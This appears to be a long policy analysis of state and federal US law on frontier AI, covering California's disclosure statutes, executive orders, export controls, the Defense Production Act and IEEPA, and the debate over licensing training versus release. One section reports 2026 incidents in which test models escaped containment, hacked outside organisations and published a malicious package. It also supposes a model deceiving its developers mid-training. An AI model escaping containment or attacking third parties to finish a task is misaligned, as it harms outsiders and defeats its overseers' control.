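AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train a generative AI system before they make the system available to Californians. It applies to systems and substantial modifications released since the start of 2022, with a first deadline of January 1, 2026. Developers do not need the state to approve the data.

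Newsom signed two bills on AI audits on September 9, 2026. According to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), he said the scale of the technology "demands sustained action from every level of government". Neither bill appears to require developers to undergo audits.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor needs the state's approval to carry the designation. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the law does not require anyone to hire such an organization or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating an AI system". Companies may still want an audit, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that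 followed the identified standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

The signed version of AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzed an earlier version, which set up enrollment through the Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for AI audits conducted under state statutes. Based on these descriptions, the standards bind auditors when another statute requires an audit, and AB 1405 does not itself require developers to get one. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors but does not require an audit, so the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have made compulsory remains optional.

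### One developer from planning to release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train its first frontier model in California. The training run will use 1.2×10^26 operations and take 69 days on the company's 50,000 chips. The table shows how SB 53 and AB 2013 apply to the company.

| Stage | What the company must do | What it must tell the state |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nothing yet; it becomes a frontier developer only when training starts | Nothing |
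| Day 1, training starts | Publish and follow a framework; inform safety staff of their rights and open an anonymous channel | Nothing |
| About day 58, the total passes 10^26 | Watch for critical safety incidents in what is now a frontier model | Any such incident, within 15 days; an imminent danger to life, within 24 hours |
| After day 69, in-house use | Manage the risks of internal use as its framework provides | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months |
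| Release | Publish the transparency report and the training-data documentation | Nothing directly; both documents go on its website |
| After release | Review the framework yearly and publish material changes | Incidents and internal-use summaries, as before |

Under SB 53, California may learn nothing about a training run until it is nearly over. The law requires a published framework, but developers need not announce any particular run in it, and there is no separate deadline for a company's first framework. Biden's executive order, while in force, required developers to report planned training, and SB 1047 would have required them to send the attorney general a safety protocol before training began.

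The reporting requirement also has a gap during training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one "that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a total this company would reach after about 58 days. If the unfinished model started deceiving its developers on day 40, a literal reading would make a report voluntary, since the law only encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models. If the deception started on day 60 and the company discovered it at once, the report would be due by day 75, six days after the run had finished.

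The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office order the company to stop training, delete the model or wait while officials study what happened.

SB 53 also does not let the state refuse permission to release a model. If a company's tests show that its model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must summarize that finding in its transparency report, which it can publish at the same time as the model. If the company's framework forbids releasing such a model, the release breaks the law and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework permits the release with certain safeguards and the company has them in place, it has complied with SB 53. The attorney general would need another law to stop the release, such as the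 unfair-competition statute that nonprofits have invoked in a suit to halt frontier development.

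## What does federal law require now, and could a president go further?

Federal law does not require a general license to train an AI model in the United States. The 2023 reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Neither Congress nor any agency has created a general training license since. Export control law is a partial exception because it can require a license to help certain foreign parties train models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used it to restrict access to two finished models from Anthropic.

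A president who wanted to require licenses for AI training in the United States would need authority from an existing statute. The two usual candidates are the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress wrote both for other purposes, and a court would probably strike down a general licensing requirement for training based on either.

### What replaced the 2023 order

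The revoking order was Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, but never finalized it, so no regulation kept the reporting duty in force. Trump's later order on state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, did not create a federal license either.

The main federal arrangement for testing frontier models now comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners,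 and work with officials to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order has no compute threshold, so a developer planning a run of 1.2×10^26 operations cannot tell from the run's size whether the framework will apply.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The disclaimer only prevents agencies from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves whatever authority they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one such law against Anthropic ten days after the order.

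The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

A second arrangement deals with training directly. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

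- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. On December 3, the chairs of his AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that misses that deadline breaks a promise to the president but can keep training.

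### Is the voluntary system really a license?

Some critics think the government already licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone in June 2026, but at the government's request it first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

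OpenAI could have refused the request without violating Executive Order 14409, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a vulnerability or withdraw its model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. The critics are right about the pressure, because a request is hard to call voluntary when the likely alternative is a legal order. But in both cases the pressure concerned the release of models that the companies had already trained.

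### Export licenses for weights and training services

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The system covers software and technology as well as physical goods such as chips. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule generally does not apply to permanent residents.

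In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations and exempted open-weight models. Sending covered weights abroad would have required a license, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries. A US company could still have trained a model of any size at home without permission.

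Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). No general listing for the weights of large models has replaced it.

**The May 2025 statement.** On the day it announced the rescission, Commerce also published a policy statement on training. It warned that existing rules may require a license when a company knows that a model will serve a weapon of mass destruction or a foreign military-intelligence agency, and that the training is for a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The warning covered:

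- shipping advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them for such training
- a foreign provider's decision to switch chips it already has to such training
- any support or service from a US person, including a US company, that may assist such training.

The last item is the closest thing in federal law to a training license. A US cloud company asked to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would need permission for the work itself, even if no chip or file left the country. The requirement depends on who the customer is and what the provider knows, not on the model's size. The statement explained rules already in force, so it created no new duty for ordinary domestic training.

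The document that repealed the Diffusion Rule also created a broader control on overseas data centers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments on it.

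BIS wants to stop these companies from training advanced models on rented US chips. According to the rule's summary, the license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. Unlike the May 2025 statement, the summary does not mention a military purpose. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products. The license is for the chips, so a US developer training its own model in a US data center does not need one.

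### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including to foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos but did not mention exemptions for Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public in November.

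Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a regulation. Commerce had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

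Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a BIS regulation allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for a restriction on every foreign person, including Canadians.

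It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends prompts and receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to controlled items. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

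Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority "facially plausible" and distinguishes three things it might be controlling. The model's weights are the easiest to treat as technology. Its outputs might also qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Control over all access to the running model is the hardest to justify, because most of what a user gets from it is harmless.

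Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. It argues that a chatbot's answers should not count as a controlled release, even though foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on them, a technique called distillation. The government could argue that this makes access a transfer of the technology, but the essay compares the answers to object code, the form of software that computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write, but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good argument against a ban on all foreign access, but it does not help a company whose foreign employees handle the model's weights.

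Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's statutory power.

The order did not regulate the decision to train, but a similar one could disrupt a training run. If Commerce sent a letter about a model still in training, the company would have to get licenses for foreign researchers with access to the weights or take them off the project. A company that depended on those researchers might have to stop training. If it could finish the run with US citizens and permanent residents, and kept the weights in the country, export law would give Commerce no obvious way to stop the run.

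### Could the Defense Production Act support a license?

The DPA is the most obvious place for a president to look for licensing power, since Biden relied on it in 2023.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to perform national defense contracts before other work. The government could use it to put a Defense Department order for computing time ahead of a company's training run. The company could resume training as soon as it had filled the order, however dangerous its model.

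**Allocation.** The same section lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A president might declare that advanced chips are materials and data centers are facilities, then allocate them only to developers that meet safety conditions, which would in practice be a licensing requirement.

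The federal government has used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require permission before. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used its allocation power under the act to forbid exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval. The Commerce Department's DPA regulations also describe allocation directives that can prohibit the use of selected items.

The masks were scarce, however, and American hospitals needed them. Section 101(b) lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without significantly disrupting that market. He could perhaps make those findings about chips during a severe shortage, but a safety license would have to work even when chips were plentiful.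 If the government wants to stop a training run because of what the model may do, giving the chips to someone else would not help, since the new owner could train the same model.

Section 102 of the Defense Production Act prohibits hoarding, which it defines as accumulating designated scarce materials beyond the reasonable demands of business or personal use, or accumulating them to resell above market prices. If AI chips were designated, a company that bought 50,000 and left most of them in a warehouse might violate the section, but one that ran all of them for 69 days to train a model would have a good claim to be using them for its business. The section does not let the president decide which business uses are safe enough.

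Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, records, inspections and testimony to administer the act or to study whether US industry can support national defense. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers rested mainly on this power. Critics objected that the power was meant for surveys of industry, not for continuing reports on the safety of commercial products. Supporters could reply that the government cannot judge the industrial base for AI without knowing what the leading companies are building and how well they protect it. That is a reasonable case for requiring reports, but even on this reading, section 705 would let the president require developers only to notify the government, not to obtain a license.

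These powers are also temporary. The act's 2018 renewal extended them only to September 30, 2025, so a president can use them now only if a later extension is in force.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

IEEPA looks more promising at first because it lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The Treasury Department already uses it to run a licensing system. Sanctions ban dealings with a country or person, and Treasury licenses exceptions.

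To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Except during armed hostilities or an attack on the country, the law covers only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A US company training a model on its own chips, for its own use, may not be making any such transaction. The government could argue that foreign lenders, foreign customers or chips rented from a foreign owner create a foreign interest, and courts have interpreted "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But a company could restructure its financing to avoid the rule, and developers with the fewest foreign ties would escape a licensing requirement that applied to their competitors.

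The act also bars the president from regulating the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. Federal courts relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempts to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review notes that a model and its outputs are arguably informational materials too. The limit would be a serious obstacle to banning foreign access to a chatbot, but a smaller obstacle to controlling a training run before there is anything to export.

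In February 2026, the Supreme Court gave presidents another reason for caution when it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation, but the majority concluded that this power does not include the power to tax.

The ruling leaves open licensing under IEEPA, because the act's wording fits a ban with licensed exceptions much better than it fit a tariff. But it suggests that the Court will not read the statute more broadly because a president has declared an emergency. A president would have to explain how a law about foreign property covers what an American company does with its own computers, and could not rely on the word "regulate" alone.

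### Major questions and Loper Bright

The tariff case also divided the justices over the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it read this phrase to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Court rejected that reading because the agency had relied on a little-used provision of an old statute to claim the power to restructure an industry, after Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

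A president who based a training license on the Defense Production Act (DPA) would be using a Korean War law on industrial supply to decide who may build one of the most valuable technologies in the world. Congress has considered AI licensing since 2023 without enacting it, and bills are pending. A court applying the major questions doctrine would look for words that clearly give the president power to approve training, and neither the DPA nor the International Emergency Economic Powers Act has any.

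A court is less certain to apply the doctrine to an order about national security. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it to reject a president's claim of emergency power. The three liberal justices reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A president defending a training license would want to present it as foreign policy, perhaps as a way to keep dangerous models from China. That would be harder if the license covered every large domestic training run.

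*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes creative readings even riskier. It ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it for a long time. BIS's three old opinions on remote access would therefore cause it trouble, since it would be asking a court to respect an interpretation it had adopted only for this dispute.

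In export cases, the government can answer a *Loper Bright* challenge by pointing out that the decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from that law's rules on judicial review. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it would have fewer grounds for challenging the agency's reasoning.

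### The best case for the president

A president's lawyers would do best to combine narrower powers rather than claim a general power to license AI. The government could use the Defense Production Act to find out who was planning a large training run. If a particular model looked dangerous, the Commerce Department could send its developer an "is informed" letter covering the weights, foreign staff and foreign customers. Congress gave the executive broad discretion over exports because threats can develop faster than legislation, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a president about how a foreign intelligence service might use a powerful hacking tool.

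This approach can also work in practice, even if its legal basis is weak. Anthropic shut down its models within hours of receiving the letter, before any court could rule. A company that expects such a letter may ask for approval in advance, which would give the government much of what a licensing requirement would.

The argument for presidential power is persuasive for a short emergency involving one model and a foreign threat, but it does not justify a standing rule requiring permission for every large training run. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute gave him that power. Training a model in the United States is a domestic activity, as steelmaking was, so a president who claimed a constitutional power to forbid it would face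 the same objection.

A system of private letters also gives developers no published standard to meet, and it makes favoritism easy. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. He concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process for it.

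### What Congress would have to supply

Congress has ample power to require a training license. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, and training a frontier model uses chips and other equipment from many places to make a product that the developer usually sells nationwide. Congress could probably require a license even for a model that a company kept in-house. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban growing marijuana at home for personal medical use, because such growing, taken as a whole, could affect the national market. The Court held in the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act that Congress cannot use the clause to make people enter a market, but a training license would apply only to developers that had chosen to train.

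The statute would have to give the licensing power explicitly to a named agency. A good model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it unlawful to build or operate a nuclear reactor without a license from the responsible commission, apart from certain government uses. The commission therefore doesn't have to infer its power from vaguer language. An AI law could similarly prohibit training runs above a stated threshold without a license from, for example, the secretary of commerce, which would answer most of the objection under the major questions doctrine.

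Congress could also authorize the agency to update the threshold. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can give an agency discretion to define a term or fill in details, and a court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Without that authorization, an agency that lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would probably lose in court, even if its technical reasons were good.

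The last requirement comes from the nondelegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. A statute satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the fees that fund telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. Opponents argued that Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission set what amounted to a tax with no real limit. The Court upheld the program 6–3. It asked whether Congress had made clear the agency's general policy and the limits of its authority, and found that requirements such as "sufficient" funding set both a minimum and a maximum.

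The test is fairly easy to pass. In 1943 the Court upheld a broadcast licensing law that required the commission to act in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A law that required an AI agency to license only "safe" models might survive too. But the Court also held in *Consumers' Research* that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, and three justices wanted a stricter test. A careful drafter would name the harms that justify a refusal, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, specify how likely they must be, and list the evidence the agency must consider.

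## Why license training rather than release?

The usual argument for requiring a license before training is that a model can do damage before anyone releases it, so waiting for the finished model would be too late. A license for release is easier to defend, because an agency can test the finished model while few outsiders have used it.

### The case for acting earlier

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might require a license to develop an AI model in addition to a license to deploy it widely. They saw deployment licenses as more familiar, since drug regulation works that way. One of their main reasons for licensing development was the risk of theft. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a stolen model than could build one. If an agency first examined a model when its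 developer applied to release it, criminals or a foreign government might already have a copy.

Model weights can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted the weights online, in violation of Meta's terms. A license for "wide" deployment might not have covered Meta's limited sharing. Congress could fix that by requiring a license for any sharing, but a release license would still not cover the theft of weights from the company's own servers.

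The other main reason to license training is that developers use models they haven't released. Companies try out models on staff and paid testers before launch, and they may keep some models in-house permanently, for example to develop intellectual property. A release license would never apply to the models they keep in-house. The paper adds that an agency overseeing development would learn about new technology sooner and could update its rules faster.

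The paper cites two precedents, the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights and a federal program for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who possess these agents must register, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections. In both cases the government checks something that already exists, so the examples fit a license to keep and test a model better than a license to start training one. The paper would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities and warns that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively.

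Supporters of early control also point out that publishing weights is irreversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. This is a strong reason to check a model before publication, which a release license can do. Irreversibility supports a training license only when combined with the risk of theft, because a thief can publish the weights without seeking a release license.

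### What happened inside laboratories in 2026

These dangers were mostly hypothetical in 2023, but there is now some evidence of them. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model got past their containment and reached the public internet. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), they then accessed Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realize models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it.

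Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the test environment online. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before it was removed. An internal research model that Anthropic never meant to release scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them.

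The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release, though the damage seems to have been modest. One theft involved "several hundred rows of production data", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and the models appear to have been trying to finish their assigned exercises.

These incidents are weaker evidence for requiring permission to begin training. The models already existed, and the harm came from poor containment during tests that deliberately omitted the usual safeguards. A training license would have helped only if its conditions covered how the company would later test and isolate the model. A release license would not have helped, and it might have added some risk, because an agency deciding whether to allow a release would want more tests of this kind.

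OpenAI also paused limited internal use of a model when problems emerged, and restored it after changing the controls. The company told IT Brief UK, "Pre-deployment evaluations remain essential, but deployment reveals behaviors they miss." If so, an agency that reviewed a model only once, at either stage, would miss some problems.

### Approval in stages

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposes moving gradually toward a training license. A company planning a training run of 1.2×10^26 operations would at first only have to notify the government. As models became more capable, the company would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, with evidence of the model's expected abilities, details of the company's security and a plan for testing. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or do it themselves.

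In the last stage, the run would need the regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. It should not go ahead unless the regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough. Belfield would add a separate approval before release, testing during training, and audits of large data centers to detect secret runs. Companies that refused oversight could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

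The gradual approach lets a government learn before it starts refusing permission. But Belfield ties each step to rising capabilities and risks without specifying how much they must rise. A statute would have to specify this or clearly leave it to the agency. If Congress authorized only notification, courts would be unlikely to let an agency add an approval requirement later. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever-larger training runs, and Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if it didn't.

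### Can an agency judge a model that does not exist?

SB 1047's critics complained that developers would need test results before they had a model to test. Supporters of licensing concede much of this point. Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous method for determining in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as training grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it, but argues that this is becoming harder as companies rely less on scaling up pre-training.

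Guha and colleagues argue that premarket tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common accidents, and that a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers experiment on small versions first, pause partway through training to run tests, and avoid using much more compute than the largest model known to be safe. These measures would help, but they would require months of supervision rather than a single decision.

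A better reply is that many useful license conditions require no prediction. Before a run starts, an agency can check how well the company protects its weights, whether its test machines are offline, and who has the authority to stop the run. The difficulty of prediction is a serious objection to a license that requires proof that the future model will be safe, but it hardly applies to one that covers security and containment.

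### Does harm begin only with use?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, rejects development licenses on principle in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that training a model cannot be harmful because models are mathematical functions that cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses them. He also argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never be used for a bad purpose. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical labs directly.

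Guha and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where poorly regulated laboratories may be the larger problem. They found pointers on Wikipedia much like those chatbots gave in a widely reported 2023 study. Their comparison was a useful check on the headlines of the time, but we can infer little from it about 2026 models.

Testing a model is also a way of using it, which is a problem for Howard's argument. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in tests, so a regulator that waited for customers to start using the models would have missed them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, may develop during training, and that users generally won't be able to detect them.

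They also doubt that regulating use is the less burdensome option. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced important decisions about people. On their reading, a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the post.

### Would a license protect the leading companies?

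Howard expects licensing to concentrate power. A newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the leaders' models, and the board that gave it could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thinks restricting access to the best models would make them more attractive to thieves.

Guha and colleagues compare AI with drugs, citing a study of 63 new products that put the median cost of reaching the market at $1.141 billion. That figure includes research, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to more occupational licensing in health care, which suggests that established practitioners can benefit from licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of their argument, warns that a license could impede useful safety research by developers with few resources.

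Belfield replies that small companies already cannot compete to train the largest models. He projects that by 2030 the largest run could use 2×10^29 operations and 5 gigawatts of power, with cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Compliance would cost little by comparison, and regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidizing smaller developers' compliance. To limit regulatory capture, they also suggest involving many interest groups in writing the rules and making regulators wait before taking jobs with the companies they supervised.

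Belfield's answer rebuts the claim that a license would keep out startups, provided the threshold rises with the frontier. But it does not resolve the concern about regulatory capture. If anything, it makes that problem look worse, because an agency that supervised a few very rich companies and depended on them for expertise would be unusually easy to influence.

Officials can also abuse a licensing power without industry's help. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". Published standards would reduce this danger whether the license covered training or release.

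### Open weights and foreign competition

Howard also worries about open-weight models. Anyone can retrain a published model for a new purpose, so its developer can never offer the safety guarantees that a company running a closed service can. Howard still thinks society is safer when many experts can study the best models, find their flaws and build defenses. Anderljung and colleagues also value open models but would hold back the most dangerous ones until they can be deployed safely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet while the vendor fixes it.

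A release license would probably hurt open-weight developers more than a training license would, because it controls publication. A training license would hurt them mainly if the agency made them promise at the outset not to publish. The law's wording also matters, and *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) traces SB 1047's problems for open-source developers to its failure to define "deploy" and "release". These are different acts, since a developer can publish weights without offering a service, and a company can sell access to a model without publishing it.

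A US license would also leave foreign developers free to train at home. Guha and colleagues expect American demand for models to encourage foreign companies to evade the license. Anderljung and colleagues worry that US companies might move abroad, and suggest applying the rules to any model people in the country can use. This is sensible, but it amounts to a release license. The United States could bar an unlicensed foreign company from selling to Americans much more easily than it could inspect that company's training run. Neither kind of license would easily stop Americans from downloading weights published abroad.

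Belfield would go further and deny advanced chips to countries that lack certified regulation of their own. Howard thinks limits on computing are unenforceable because volunteers around the world could pool their gaming computers to train a model. Belfield agrees that advances in this kind of distributed training would undermine his own plan.

Delay gives foreign competitors time to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and they doubt that such timelines would suit frontier models. A training license that took ten months could erase a US company's lead over open-weight rivals, including foreign ones.

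### The alternatives

A legislature could also regulate the company as a whole, make developers pay for harm, or require audits. The table compares these options with the two licenses.

| Approach | Harm before release | Published weights | Foreign developers | Burden on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to train | Can require security and safe testing in advance | Can forbid publication as a condition | Does not cover training abroad | Must apply before having a product |
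| License to release | Comes too late for theft and internal use | Can stop publication | Can cover anyone selling to Americans | Must pay for training without knowing whether it can sell the model |
| Regulation of the company | Can cover security, staff and internal use at all times | Depends on the duties chosen | Hard to apply to companies with no US business | None below the size threshold |
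| Liability | Compensates victims afterward; may deter carelessness | Cannot recall them, and the culprit may be hard to trace | Victims may struggle to collect | No application, but one claim could be ruinous |
| Mandatory audits | Can find weak security, but cannot stop a run alone | Can give warning before publication | Hard to enforce without a US presence | Audit fees |

The most serious alternative to licensing training is regulating the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. They compare AI companies to banks, whose risks change from day to day, rather than to drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory. Rules for the whole company could cover insider threats, the theft of a valuable algorithm,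 or a group of small models that are dangerous only in combination. They would also avoid the difficulties of a threshold based on training compute.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to the possibility that cheap models from small companies could also become dangerous.

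A law that regulates the company may or may not require it to get permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and the options they describe range from disclosure to the site licenses and constant inspections used for nuclear power. Congress could license a company to train frontier models, as governments license banks, and then supervise it continuously. That would deal with testing and internal use better than a separate decision on each training run, but revoking the license would be so drastic that an agency might hesitate to do it.

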